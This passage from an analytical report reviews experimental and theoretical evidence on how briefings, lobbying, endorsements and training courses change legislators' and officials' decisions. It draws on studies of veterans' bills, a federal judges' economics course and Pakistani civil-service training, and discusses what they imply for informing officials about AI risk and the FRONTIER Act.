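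Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which Zelizer had briefed them and 8.1% of the others, so briefing about 20 legislators on a bill added one cosponsor. Each meeting covered four bills, so about five meetings produced one extra signature. The plausible range for the effect is 1 to 10 percentage points, so adding one cosponsor could take as few as 10 briefings or as many as 90.

The briefings mostly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured how often each legislator had signed other bills by the same sponsor. A briefing made almost no difference to legislators who had rarely done so. Among those with an average level of agreement with the sponsor, it roughly doubled the rate of cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%. This is consistent with the illustration of the three legislators, since information changes the decisions of people who are near the point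 of deciding. Briefings can therefore widen the division over a bill, because they persuade its likely supporters and leave everyone else's position unchanged.

Zelizer found that the briefings had almost the same effect for bills that reached a debate in the full chamber as for bills that did not. Everyone would have heard of the debated bills, which suggests that the briefings did more than make legislators aware that the bills existed.

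One bill had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing criticized the bill. Legislators who heard the criticism were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is good evidence that legislators were listening to the content and not just doing a favour for a friendly intern, though it comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards. However, the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have opposed the bill over a flaw it no longer had.

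Zelizer ran a separate experiment with a caucus of first-term legislators from both parties, who discussed randomly chosen bills at their meetings. Discussion increased both cosponsorship and votes, and the increase was largest among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer's explanation is that legislators are wary of the other party's bills because they know least about them. If that is right, a private briefing and a discussion across party lines may influence different people.

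Information about voters' opinions can directly change how legislators vote. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. They received one relevant number shortly before a vote, without having to log in to a dashboard, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Kalla and Porter. The information was also about what their voters wanted rather than whether the policy would work. The experiment therefore shows that legislators respond to information about their political interests, but they may still care little about other evidence.

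**In Congress**, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a more intensive programme with 96 offices in 2019 (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). Programme staff asked each office in the programme what it needed to know about child and family policy, then set up meetings with researchers who worked on those questions. The comparison offices received publicly available research materials.

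Over the next six months, offices in the programme were 23% more likely than comparison offices to introduce bills with research language. The programme did not increase the number of offices that introduced child and family bills. Aides in the programme also rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but not as more valuable for making policy decisions directly or for arguing for or against existing proposals.

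These results are harder to interpret than a vote. Crowley and colleagues counted a bill as using research if it cited studies or statistics or called for new studies. An office could meet that standard by adding a paragraph of findings to a bill it had already decided to write. The gap between the two survey answers also suggests that research may not have changed policy decisions, since aides came to value it as background without saying that it should settle policy. But the trial lasted only months, and a change in how an office thinks about a problem could affect bills it writes years later.

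### When one briefing reaches several legislators

A briefing may also influence people who did not attend. Legislators often decide how to act by following a trusted colleague who knows the subject better, a practice called cue-taking. Its effect is hard to measure because legislators tend to trust colleagues who would have agreed with them anyway.

*Is Position-Taking Contagious?* avoided this problem by studying shared offices. Most members of the legislature shared a suite with one or two others, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer randomly chose which of them received a briefing on a given bill. If the office-mates of briefed legislators then signed that bill more often than other legislators who had heard nothing, the briefing must have reached them indirectly. Zelizer repeated the briefings in 2016 and combined both years' results.

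In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer put this spillover at about 60% of the direct effect, meaning that for every five legislators who signed because of a briefing, about three more signed because of an office-mate. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, had put it at 80%. The estimates differ partly because each is a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers. In the dissertation, for instance, the direct effect across both years was 4.5 percentage points and the spillover was 3.5, with standard errors of nearly 2 points each.

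The spillover also comes entirely from one of the two years. It was zero in 2015 and about 6 points in 2016, according to the supplementary materials to Zelizer's paper (2018). The 2016 experiment deserves more weight because Zelizer designed it to detect spillover, by making sure that office-mates never received a briefing on the same bill. But he briefed only 25 legislators that year. An advocate from a veterans' group briefed others, with almost no effect. According to Zelizer's dissertation, Alexander Coppock looked for spillover between like-minded legislators in Butler and Nickerson's data and found little.

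Spillover appeared several weeks after the direct effect, and only for bills that reached the full chamber. This timing fits the idea that legislators turn to colleagues when they have to make a decision. Legislators who were briefed and had a briefed office-mate were about 12 points more likely to cosponsor, more than the two separate effects combined. That difference is only just distinguishable from chance. If it is real, an organisation that can brief only a few legislators might do better to choose close colleagues than to spread its meetings evenly.

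Christian Fong, who also spoke to the Niskanen Center, found something similar in Congress without an experiment. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else in Congress was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They already voted together 73% of the time, so there was little disagreement left to remove. Fong's explanation is that the new committee member had learned about the subject and friends followed. Many votes are on technical questions with no obvious liberal or conservative answer, so a knowledgeable friend is useful.

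### The experiment on AI

The one large field experiment on informing legislators about AI measured whether they would pay attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*) worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email the offices of about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the country, inviting them to a webinar on AI that December.

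The researchers randomly assigned six versions of the email. A third of the emails told a story, a third offered factual information from experts, and the rest gave only background on the think tank. Within each group, half emphasised economic and technological competition and half ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar and attended it.

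Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background email, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. This suggests that even on a technical subject, technical material isn't necessary to get a legislator's attention. Schiff and Schiff also found that emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition in both parties.

The percentages are relative increases, which tend to look large when few people respond. If 5% of offices had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%, or 17 more offices for every 1,000 emails. The background email linked only to the think tank's website, so some of the increase may reflect that a news story or a fact sheet is more tempting to open. Some of the clicks could also have come from aides.

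Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails, as did states that had not yet passed any laws on AI. The first result is discouraging for anyone hoping to reach the legislators with the least help. The second suggests that officials look for information when a subject is new to them, which is a reason to reach them early.

The experiment did not test whether anyone learned anything, changed their mind or acted differently. It took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and the emails were about competition and ethics and did not focus on catastrophic risk. An organisation can therefore learn from it how to get a legislator to open a document on AI. The best evidence on whether officials then change their beliefs or actions still comes from studies on preschools, taxes and veterans.

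### From veterans' bills to AI risk

Those subjects were easier than AI risk. Almost every legislator wanted to help veterans, so the question was what each bill would do. Mayors wanted more revenue, and researchers could tell them roughly how much the letters raised. Researchers can't give officials similar evidence on AI risk, because no trial has tested whether auditing AI developers prevents catastrophes.

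How much this matters depends on what the briefing is meant to teach. A briefing might cover whether the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could see unredacted company records. That is a fact about a bill, much like the facts in Zelizer's one-page reports, and there is decent reason to think legislators would learn it and sometimes act on it. Officials can also check what a model did in a safety test. But specialists disagree widely about the probability that AI systems will escape human control. An official who hears one expert call it likely and another call it remote has little reason to raise or lower their own estimate. Some officials may need a course to follow the disagreement, and even then they may end up as divided as the experts.

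Competing information should also weaken the effect. The legislators Zelizer studied had hardly any other source of information on veterans' bills. None of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists in the state represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on the subject. On AI, a legislator may hear from both safety groups and technology companies. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he would expect much less spillover on contested and prominent issues, because legislators already know more about them.

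But a prominent bill can have obscure provisions, which weakens this argument. Most members of Congress have presumably heard that AI might be dangerous, but far fewer will know which companies the FRONTIER Act exempts or how soon a verifier has to report an imminent risk. On questions like these, they may be about as uninformed as the legislators Zelizer studied were about military scholarships, and just as willing to follow a colleague who has read the bill.

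Partisanship is a more serious obstacle. The Danish politicians misread simple figures on subjects their parties had long disagreed about. AI policy as a whole is not yet that divisive, but Jacobson and colleagues found that particular remedies, such as rules on racial bias, could quickly make it so. Evidence that the Brazilian officials would have accepted could start to look partisan once party leaders have taken sides, so an early briefing has a better chance of persuading officials.

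Legislators also have a much harder time than mayors turning a new belief into policy. If Zelizer's average effect held in the US House of Representatives, briefing all 435 members on the FRONTIER Act would add about 23 cosponsors, and a majority is 218. The real number would probably be lower, since the bill is more divisive and the members are harder to reach. Twenty more votes can decide a close contest but can't pass a bill that most members oppose for reasons unrelated to what they know.

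Finally, even an excellent briefing can go out of date. A member briefed on the FRONTIER Act in July may now be supporting or opposing provisions that Trahan is rewriting.

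## Why the same facts persuade from one source and not another

When Adam Zelizer repeated his briefings on veterans' bills in 2016, a second person gave the same briefings to other legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) compared the results. Zelizer again worked as a staffer for the legislature's veterans caucus. The other briefer was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned for a state senator, still attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on a public-access television show. The researchers randomly assigned 29 legislators to the staffer, 24 to the advocate and 28 to neither. As in 2015, each meeting covered four of 16 bills, chosen at random.

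Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer was assigned to brief them on, 13.5% of those assigned to the advocate, and 16.3% of those nobody was assigned to cover. But much of the staffer's lead was luck, because two bills that were popular anyway came up unusually often in his meetings. When Camp and colleagues compared support for the same bills, the staffer's briefings raised it by about four percentage points and the advocate's lowered it by about one.

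The staffer's effect plausibly lies between about minus 2 and plus 10 points, so it could be zero. Chance could also have produced the five-point gap between the two briefers. The result for the advocate is firmer, because his effect probably lies between minus 5 and plus 3, below the five points that Zelizer's briefings had added the year before. But the experiment had only one advocate and one staffer, who was also one of the researchers. The result would have looked the same if Zelizer was simply better at explaining bills.

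Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments with professional lobbyists for colleges in a northeastern state, and found no effect in any of them. In 2016 and 2017 a private college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for two programmes in the state budget. The lobbyist added a one-page research report for one of the two programmes, chosen at random for each legislator. In 2018 the president of a college trade association emailed about half of the legislators, chosen at random, about student aid. Legislators posted 21 supportive tweets in the first two experiments and none in the last. Tweets are a weak measure, since a legislator can agree with a lobbyist and see no reason to tweet about it. The experiments also didn't compare the lobbyists with a staffer. They suggest that a lobbyist's fact sheet does little, but legislators might have ignored the same sheet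 from anyone.

### Party labels and dinner

In *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, Pereira (2021) ran a much larger test of whether the source matters. Welcoming America, a nonprofit that promotes the inclusion of immigrants, emailed 18,741 local elected officials in the United States about a certification programme for local governments. The email quoted an endorsement from Salt Lake County, taken from an article that a Republican and a Democrat had both signed, so Pereira could truthfully attribute the quotation to either or both.

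About 36% of the officials opened the email. Among those in the analysis, 40.6% clicked a link when the endorsement came from their own party, 36.5% when it came from the other party and 37.1% when it came from both, according to Pereira's *Supplementary Appendix*. The joint endorsement did about as well as one from the other party. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act might therefore do better to have Obernolte and Trahan each write to their own party than to rely on a joint letter to reassure everybody.

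That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The differences are small, and a click shows interest but not agreement. Pereira inferred the party of about two-thirds of the officials from how their county had voted. The effect was clear only among Democrats, perhaps because few Republicans were interested enough in an immigration programme for the endorsement to matter. But Pereira cites an earlier survey experiment in which local officials were also less willing to adopt a conservative policy when the other party endorsed it.

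The setting can matter even when the messenger and the request stay the same. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. It asked one group to meet in their offices and another to meet in a restaurant, and left the third alone. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy on social media.

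In *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, a summary for the website Good Authority, the researchers report that legislators lobbied in restaurants supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those lobbied in their offices or not at all. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points. The larger figure may count only the legislators the lobbyist actually met. Even 12 points is more than twice the effect of Zelizer's briefings.

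It is hard to say how much of this came from informing the legislators. Grose and colleagues suggest that people away from their desks have fewer interruptions and more time to listen, in which case the legislators may have understood the policy better. They also suggest that a pleasant mood makes people more willing to comply, which would win the lobbyist support without improving anyone's judgement. The dinners worked least well on legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's, so the difference in aims still mattered.

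### Why officials discount interested advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) explained mathematically why a difference in aims makes advice less useful. Suppose an official must decide how strict an AI rule should be, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest available). The best level for the official, *t*, depends on facts that only an adviser knows. The official starts out thinking every value of *t* is equally likely. The adviser always wants a rule stricter than *t* by a fixed amount, *b*, and the official knows this.

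If the official sets the rule at *y*, the official's loss is (*y* − *t*)² and the adviser's is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Squaring makes large misses much worse than small ones. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the official can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) defines it as communication in which the messages themselves do not affect anyone's payoff.

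An adviser in this position can't credibly report the exact value of *t*. If the official believed exact numbers, the adviser would add *b* to every report and get the stricter rule. The official would start subtracting *b*, the adviser would exaggerate more, and the official would soon learn nothing from the numbers. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can convey only which of several ranges *t* falls in. A range is easier to believe because the adviser can't exaggerate slightly, only name a higher range, and that may lead to a rule that is too strict even for the adviser.

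In an example with *b* = 0.1, the adviser can send one of two messages, "low" or "high". The official responds to each message by setting the rule at the middle of its range. The adviser must be indifferent between the messages at the boundary between the ranges, or they would misreport values close to it. A boundary at 0.3 meets this condition because "low" then leads to a rule of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65, and an adviser who knows that *t* is exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, halfway between the two.

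The same condition makes each range 4*b* wider than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the narrowest has width *w*, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, the largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| Gap in aims (*b*) | Most ranges the adviser can convey | Official's expected loss |
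|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |

An official with no advice sets the rule at 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12, about 0.083. With a gap of 0.1, the two messages reduce this to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, about 0.031, a fall of more than 60%. With a gap of 0.25, the adviser may know everything about AI risk and still be unable to tell the official anything useful.

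These are also the best possible outcomes. Whatever the size of the gap, the official may ignore everything the adviser says, which leaves the adviser no reason to say anything meaningful. Sobel calls this a babbling equilibrium.

The adviser loses from this too. With a gap of 0.1, the adviser's expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if they could bind themselves to tell the exact truth and the official knew it. An advocate with strong views therefore has a selfish reason to make their honesty easy to check.

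The model fits the veterans experiment reasonably well, since legislators could assume that the advocate would favour a veterans' bill even if it cost the state too much. They may have expected more balance from a nonpartisan caucus staffer. But much of the material was facts about existing law and the bills' provisions, which legislators could have checked. The model applies only if they had no time to check, or if they worried about what the advocate had left out.

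### Lobbying as help for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offered a rival account in which lobbyists mostly do not try to change minds. It set out to explain why studies going back to the 1960s had found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and rarely approach opponents or the undecided. That would be a strange use of their time if the purpose of lobbying were persuasion.

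Their explanation is that agreement alone does not get a bill passed. Someone has to draft it, find allies, answer objections and negotiate changes, and a legislator who cares about ten subjects has time to work seriously on only a few. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can supply analysis, draft amendments and news of what other members intend to do. Work on that subject then takes the legislator less time and effort, so they do more of it. In economic terms, the lobbyist expands the legislator's budget of time and effort without changing their preferences.

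If a lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, aides can spend the time they save on other issues. Lobbyists therefore do better to offer help that requires the legislator's own effort, such as an amendment that an aide must develop and defend. They should also concentrate on strong supporters, who will spend more of the saved time on the shared cause. Hall and Deardorff argue that their account explains why legislators make time for public interest groups that have no money or votes to offer. Many AI safety groups are in that position.

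Later research supports parts of this account. *Seeking Friends and Influencers*, a study of eight years of meeting records from Chile's Congress, found that business and labour groups most often contacted likely friends but also met others. In *Protection by Covariance*, Serlin and You (2026) used US tariff data from 1989 to 2016 to test the effect on policy. If lobbying makes friendly legislators more influential, it should also benefit other industries in their districts, including those that do not lobby.

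Serlin and You found this pattern when they measured how much each industry's locations overlapped with those of large industries that had much to gain from lobbying. A two-standard-deviation increase in this overlap went with tariffs higher by 17% or 24% of the average, depending on how they measured tariffs. They got similar results when redistricting alone changed which industries shared a legislator. This is good evidence that lobbying can work without persuading anyone, at least on trade, but they had to infer who lobbied whom from lobbyists' campaign donations.

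The leakage could matter for AI policy. An organisation that helps a sympathetic legislator with a safety bill also frees the legislator's aides to work on other causes, some of which the organisation might oppose.

Hall and Deardorff's account explains the failed lobbying experiments fairly well. Camp and colleagues measured public support for bills and budget items whose content was largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when a friendly legislator is deciding what to write. The account does not explain a difference between the staffer and the advocate, if there really was one, because both brought the same material and so saved a legislator the same amount of work. An official who uses an advocate's draft must also trust that the advocate hasn't hidden anything harmful in it.

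Hall and Deardorff do not deny that persuasion happens, and meeting allies can be a way to persuade others. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, argue that a policymaker with little formal power can be worth lobbying if they can influence colleagues who have more. A safety group that briefs a sympathetic Republican may be trying to reach undecided Republicans who would not listen to the group. This fits the evidence that legislators follow colleagues they trust.

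### Changing the official or changing the adviser

Both accounts imply that an organisation gets more from informing officials who share its aims. In Crawford and Sobel's model, those officials can believe more of what they hear, and in Hall and Deardorff's they do more with it. Replacing officials could therefore make informing more effective. If voters replaced a legislator whose aims differed from a safety group's by 0.25 with one whose aims differed by 0.1, the group could begin to convey useful information without having learned anything new.

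But the new legislator may learn less from everyone else. Suppose the group wants rules that are 0.15 stricter than the current legislator wants, and an AI company wants rules that are looser by the same amount. Taken separately, each can tell the legislator which of two ranges the truth lies in. A replacement who is 0.05 from the group and 0.25 from the company could learn from the group which of three ranges the truth lies in, but would learn nothing from the company. Since companies know things about their own models that outsiders don't, the replacement could easily end up worse informed.

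Instead of trying to change who holds office, the group can also find a messenger who shares the current official's aims. A Republican official who distrusts a safety group may listen to a Republican computer scientist with the same test results. The shared aims must be real, because an official who discovers that an apparently neutral expert works for the group would have good reason to discount that expert's later advice.

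A permanent source inside government may have the same advantage over an outside group that the caucus staffer had over the advocate. Fellows in legislative offices might fill that role, although an official could distrust a fellow if an organisation with a stake in the issue pays the fellow's salary.

### Persuading officials with different aims

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the official being unable to check what the adviser says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which people can hide information but cannot lie about it. Economists have shown that in those models, people whose aims differ may reveal nearly everything.

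Suppose AI models fail a safety test at rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and each company can prove its own model's rate. If a company publishes nothing, an official might at first assume a rate of 50%. Every company with a rate below 50% would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then average 75%, so one at 60% would publish too. This continues until only the companies with the worst results have reason to stay silent. The official learns the failure rates even though every company wants to look safe.

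This reasoning fails if the official does not know whether a company has run the test, because silence could then mean the company has nothing to report. It also requires someone who can understand the result and confirm that it is genuine. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could do some of this checking, so the Act might help honest companies persuade officials who distrust them.

Some evidence suggests that proof of success reduces resistance. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler and colleagues, 2017) described other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies to US municipal officials. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn more about it, but emphasising that the policy had worked, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this bias. These were survey experiments that measured interest in learning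 about a policy, which is much weaker than adopting it. AI regulation also has few completed successes to describe.

An AI safety group can show an official a model finding a security flaw, and the official doesn't have to share the group's aims to believe it. But no demonstration can settle how likely AI systems are to escape human control, so the group's aims matter when the official decides whether to believe its estimate.

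**Repeated dealings** can make an adviser's judgement more credible. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist's career in Congress. Suppose a lobbyist gains 1 from an exaggeration and would lose future access worth 5 if the legislator found out. The lobbyist does better by being honest if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Legislators can raise that chance by comparing notes, as the state legislators in Alex Bores's group chat do.

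Reputation gives less protection when officials cannot find out who was right until much later. Advisers can build a record before the next vote by forecasting what AI models will be able to do in six months, but not by warning of a catastrophe, because ten years without one would be consistent with both a 5% risk and no risk at all.

The lobbyists in the experiments by Camp and colleagues all had strong relationships in the legislature, but knowing legislators for years did not help them. Legislators who received the college lobbyist's reports in both years supported the programmes 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% among those who received them in neither year, though these percentages represent only a handful of tweets. An official has reason to believe a source's next claim only if its earlier claims proved right, and repeated contact alone does not establish that record.

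**Advisers who speak against their own interest** can be more persuasive, even when officials cannot check what they say. In the example with a gap of 0.1, everyone expects the adviser to want a stricter rule. The official moves from 0.5 to 0.65 if the adviser says "high", but to 0.15 if the adviser says "low". An official should therefore take particular notice when a safety group calls a model harmless, or when a company reports that its own model is dangerous.

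Direct evidence on this is scarce. The closest example is the veterans' bill that lost support in 2015 after Zelizer, the veterans caucus's own staffer, pointed out a drafting error in it. But a drafting error is an unusually clear reason to object to a bill.

Pereira's results count slightly against the idea that people are more persuasive when they give something up to support a policy. A Republican and a Democrat who endorse the same policy have presumably put aside some party interest, but officials responded no better to their joint endorsement than to one from the other party alone. The officials may not have thought that either politician was giving anything up.

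Officials can also misjudge an adviser's interests. OpenAI's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act would be persuasive because the company appears to be accepting the burden of audits. But the Act's limits on new state rules could be worth more to OpenAI than the audits would cost.

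## Courses, exercises and demonstrations for officials

A 15-minute briefing can tell a legislator what one bill would do, but a course lasting days or weeks might also teach the legislator how to judge later bills, even on subjects the course didn't cover. The most detailed evidence that officials use courses in this way is about American judges who took economics courses.

### An economics course for federal judges

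From 1976 to 1998 the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week course once or twice a year. Its organisers paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families. The lecturers, who included the economists Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, covered supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. The Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun". By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many Democratic appointees.

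In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) examined about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences to see whether the economics course changed how judges ruled. Judges who sign up for such a course may differ from those who don't, so the researchers excluded judges who never attended. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, and checked the change against colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so a judge who had taken the course should have faced much the same cases as those colleagues.

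The comparison would still be misleading if judges signed up just as their views were changing, but the admission rule made that less likely. The institute invited every federal judge to apply and admitted them in order of application. From 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so a judge who suddenly became interested in economics couldn't count on a place that year.

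| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | +0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may have begun to shift before the course |
| Prison sentences for convicted defendants | +6 percentage points | Clear only for about two years |
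| Votes against antitrust claims | Unclear | Only about 100 cases |

The result for labour and environmental agencies is large but open to doubt. Judges' votes on these agencies had started to shift in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because they were already growing more sceptical of regulation. That early shift disappears in several alternative analyses, while the jump after the course remains. However, the jump disappears if every case is given equal weight, rather than every judge in every year.

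The course said little about criminal law, so the judges who gave harsher sentences may have been applying a general idea from economics, that people commit crimes when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If a burglar gains $1,000 and police catch one burglar in ten, the penalty must cost the burglar more than $10,000 to deter the burglary. Prison sentences rose by eight percentage points for crimes other than drug offences and by four for drug offences, though the rise of four could be chance. The smaller rise for drug offences fits what the judges heard, since Friedman always opened his lectures with the legalisation of recreational drugs. A briefing on a single bill would be very unlikely to affect so much of a judge's other work.

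The changes also lasted. Opinions contained more economic language for at least three years, and the effect on agency votes is about as large when measured over all later years as over the first six. Long-run effects are hard to estimate with this method because the comparison judges eventually took the course too.

### What the judges learned, and from whom

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to improve decisions by informing officials. Federal judges serve for life, and the same people ruled differently after a two-week course. If judges followed only the law or their party, the course would not have changed their rulings. Ash and colleagues estimate that the course could account for about a tenth of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiplied a five-point effect, the lowest of their estimates for economic cases, by the 40%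 of appeals judges who attended, which gives two points of the 20-point rise.

But the course was not neutral. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. Henry Manne, the legal scholar who founded the institute, recalled asking 11 major corporations for $10,000 each, with a pitch that emphasized antitrust, and all 11 paid. They may not have got the antitrust rulings they wanted. Ash and colleagues reported more lenient antitrust rulings in an earlier version of their study, but their later analysis found mostly statistical noise.

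The institute invited both liberal and conservative economists, so its list of lecturers looked balanced. George Priest, who regularly taught there, said that Manne kept the liberals to topics where they could do little harm: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." According to a former director, Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter showed how to predict wine prices from the weather, with a tasting afterwards. Conservative lecturers taught their material with more emphasis.

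Judges also seem to have learned the economists' concepts more than their methods. Their opinions contained no more statistical language after the course, and possibly less. Other judges did not cite those opinions more often, which is a rough sign that the opinions had not improved. However, Ash and colleagues point to earlier work by Baye and Wright, which found that litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training.

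The institute taught only mainstream economics. A course can slant decisions even if everything in it is true, and Ash and colleagues explain how using a theory by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica. In the theory, someone with a stake in a decision chooses which test to run but must report the result honestly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 regulations do more harm than good, and that a judge strikes down a regulation only if it is probably harmful. With no way to tell which ones are harmful, the judge upholds all 100. A business group then teaches the judge a test that flags all 30 harmful regulations and 29 of the 70 good ones. A flagged regulation now has about a 51% chance of being harmful (30 in 59), so the judge strikes down all 59. The judge has reasoned correctly throughout, but makes only one fewer mistake than before, 29 instead of 30, while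 the business group wins 59 cases instead of none.

A course on AI policy could do the same in either direction. It might teach officials to estimate compliance costs in detail and spend only an hour on catastrophic risk, or the reverse. To detect the slant, an official would have to ask which methods the organisers left out, because every lecture could be accurate. Preferably, the official would also learn some of those methods from people with a different stake in the policy.

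The two weeks at the hotel may not explain the whole effect. The institute's organisers kept sending judges reading material and invitations to later events, and Republican appointees who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. In the LPE Project's *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, members of the research team call training and involving judges the law-and-economics movement's "most profitable gambit". An organisation that copied the lectures but not the follow-up might see a smaller effect.

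### Teaching officials to weigh evidence

Training in Pakistan came closer to teaching method rather than doctrine. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with the academy that trains about 200 new entrants to the country's elite civil service each year, described in the study as deputy ministers. Each said which of two books they would prefer, and a lottery weighted towards that choice decided which one they got. The books were *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to how economists tell cause from coincidence, and a self-help book.

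Both groups wrote two 1,500-word essays in late 2020, one summarising their book and one applying it to their jobs. In March 2021 the best writers won shopping vouchers of up to $150 and presented their essays. Everyone also watched and discussed a 30-minute lecture by their book's author. The work was compulsory and counted towards the officials' grades, which influence their postings. Because both groups had the same tasks and prizes, extra attention can't explain the difference between them.

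The econometrics group came to value quantitative analysis much more, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*. After writing the essays, they rated its importance 0.9 points above the comparison group's 2.7 on a five-point scale, and after the lecture and discussion they rated it 1.5 points above. They also scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's own research methods assessment, enough to lift a typical official to about the 79th percentile. These scores are stronger evidence than the ratings because the research team did not ask for the assessment.

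Two months after the lectures, the officials chose between deworming schoolchildren and installing school computer labs in a small city, a decision that officials of similar rank faced at the time. The researchers first recommended the computer labs, so that any official trying to please them would choose the labs despite the evidence that followed. They then described a trial in which deworming children raised their hourly earnings 20 years later by 13%. Among trained officials who had expected a smaller gain, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while the comparison group barely changed its beliefs.

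That choice was only a survey answer, but Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) later looked at real budget requests. They reported that, a year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend money for the policy backed by trial evidence, and recommended three times as much. The training did not change their requests for school and orphanage renovations, which had no such evidence behind them.

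These effects are far larger than those of the briefings on veterans' bills, and they concern decisions that officials made long after the course. But they warrant some caution, because Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered their predictions about the budget requests only in December 2022, more than a year after the training and a month before they presented the results. Registering that late does little to rule out that they picked the outcomes that worked. They also ran a second trial with 230 tax officers to test whether training led officers to send more reminder letters and collect more tax, but had not finished analysing it in January 2023.

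The training addressed a weakness that Spohn and colleagues had found in American local officials, who gave a randomised experiment little more weight than a focus group. But it might also make officials harder to persuade about AI catastrophe. The trained Pakistani officials offered $5,000 to $8,500 more of public money for a randomised trial, but a third less for a study that compared schools with and without a programme. Most evidence on AI risk comes from safety tests, incidents and expert judgement. Officials with this training might discount weak evidence that deserves it, or wait for proof that can't arrive in time. Their respect for qualitative evidence did not fall, which makes it less likely that they would wait for such proof.

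### The trial of AI training

In October 2021 the same team registered a trial of training in AI, *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021). They planned to divide 300 Pakistani officials equally between a workshop on the benefits of AI for policymaking, a workshop on its potential harms, and no training.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) gives results from what appears to be the same project, with a somewhat different design. The researchers report that workshops on AI made officials more willing to adopt it and led them to put more money into digitisation. They also randomly assigned officials to what they call "AI fairness activism", which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and their spending on digitisation. Citizens using an online platform rated the efforts of AI-trained officials more highly, especially on land disputes,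 and rated those exposed to the activism lower. The summary gives no effect sizes, so one can't compare these results with those of the econometrics trial.

Two kinds of teaching about AI moved spending in opposite directions, so educating officials about AI does not, in general, have a predictable effect on policy. A safety organisation that pays for a general introduction to AI could make officials keener to use it without making them more worried about it. The citizens' ratings are a rare measure of consequences, but they cover public services rather than protection from dangerous models.

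This academy may also be an unusually good place to persuade people. In Mehmood, Naseer and Chen's *Altruism in governance* (2024), training junior ministers in the usefulness of empathy doubled their blood donations, though only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. New officials have good reason to take the academy's lessons seriously because their careers depend on its grades, whereas a member of Congress with ten years in office has no such incentive.

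### AI courses in Washington

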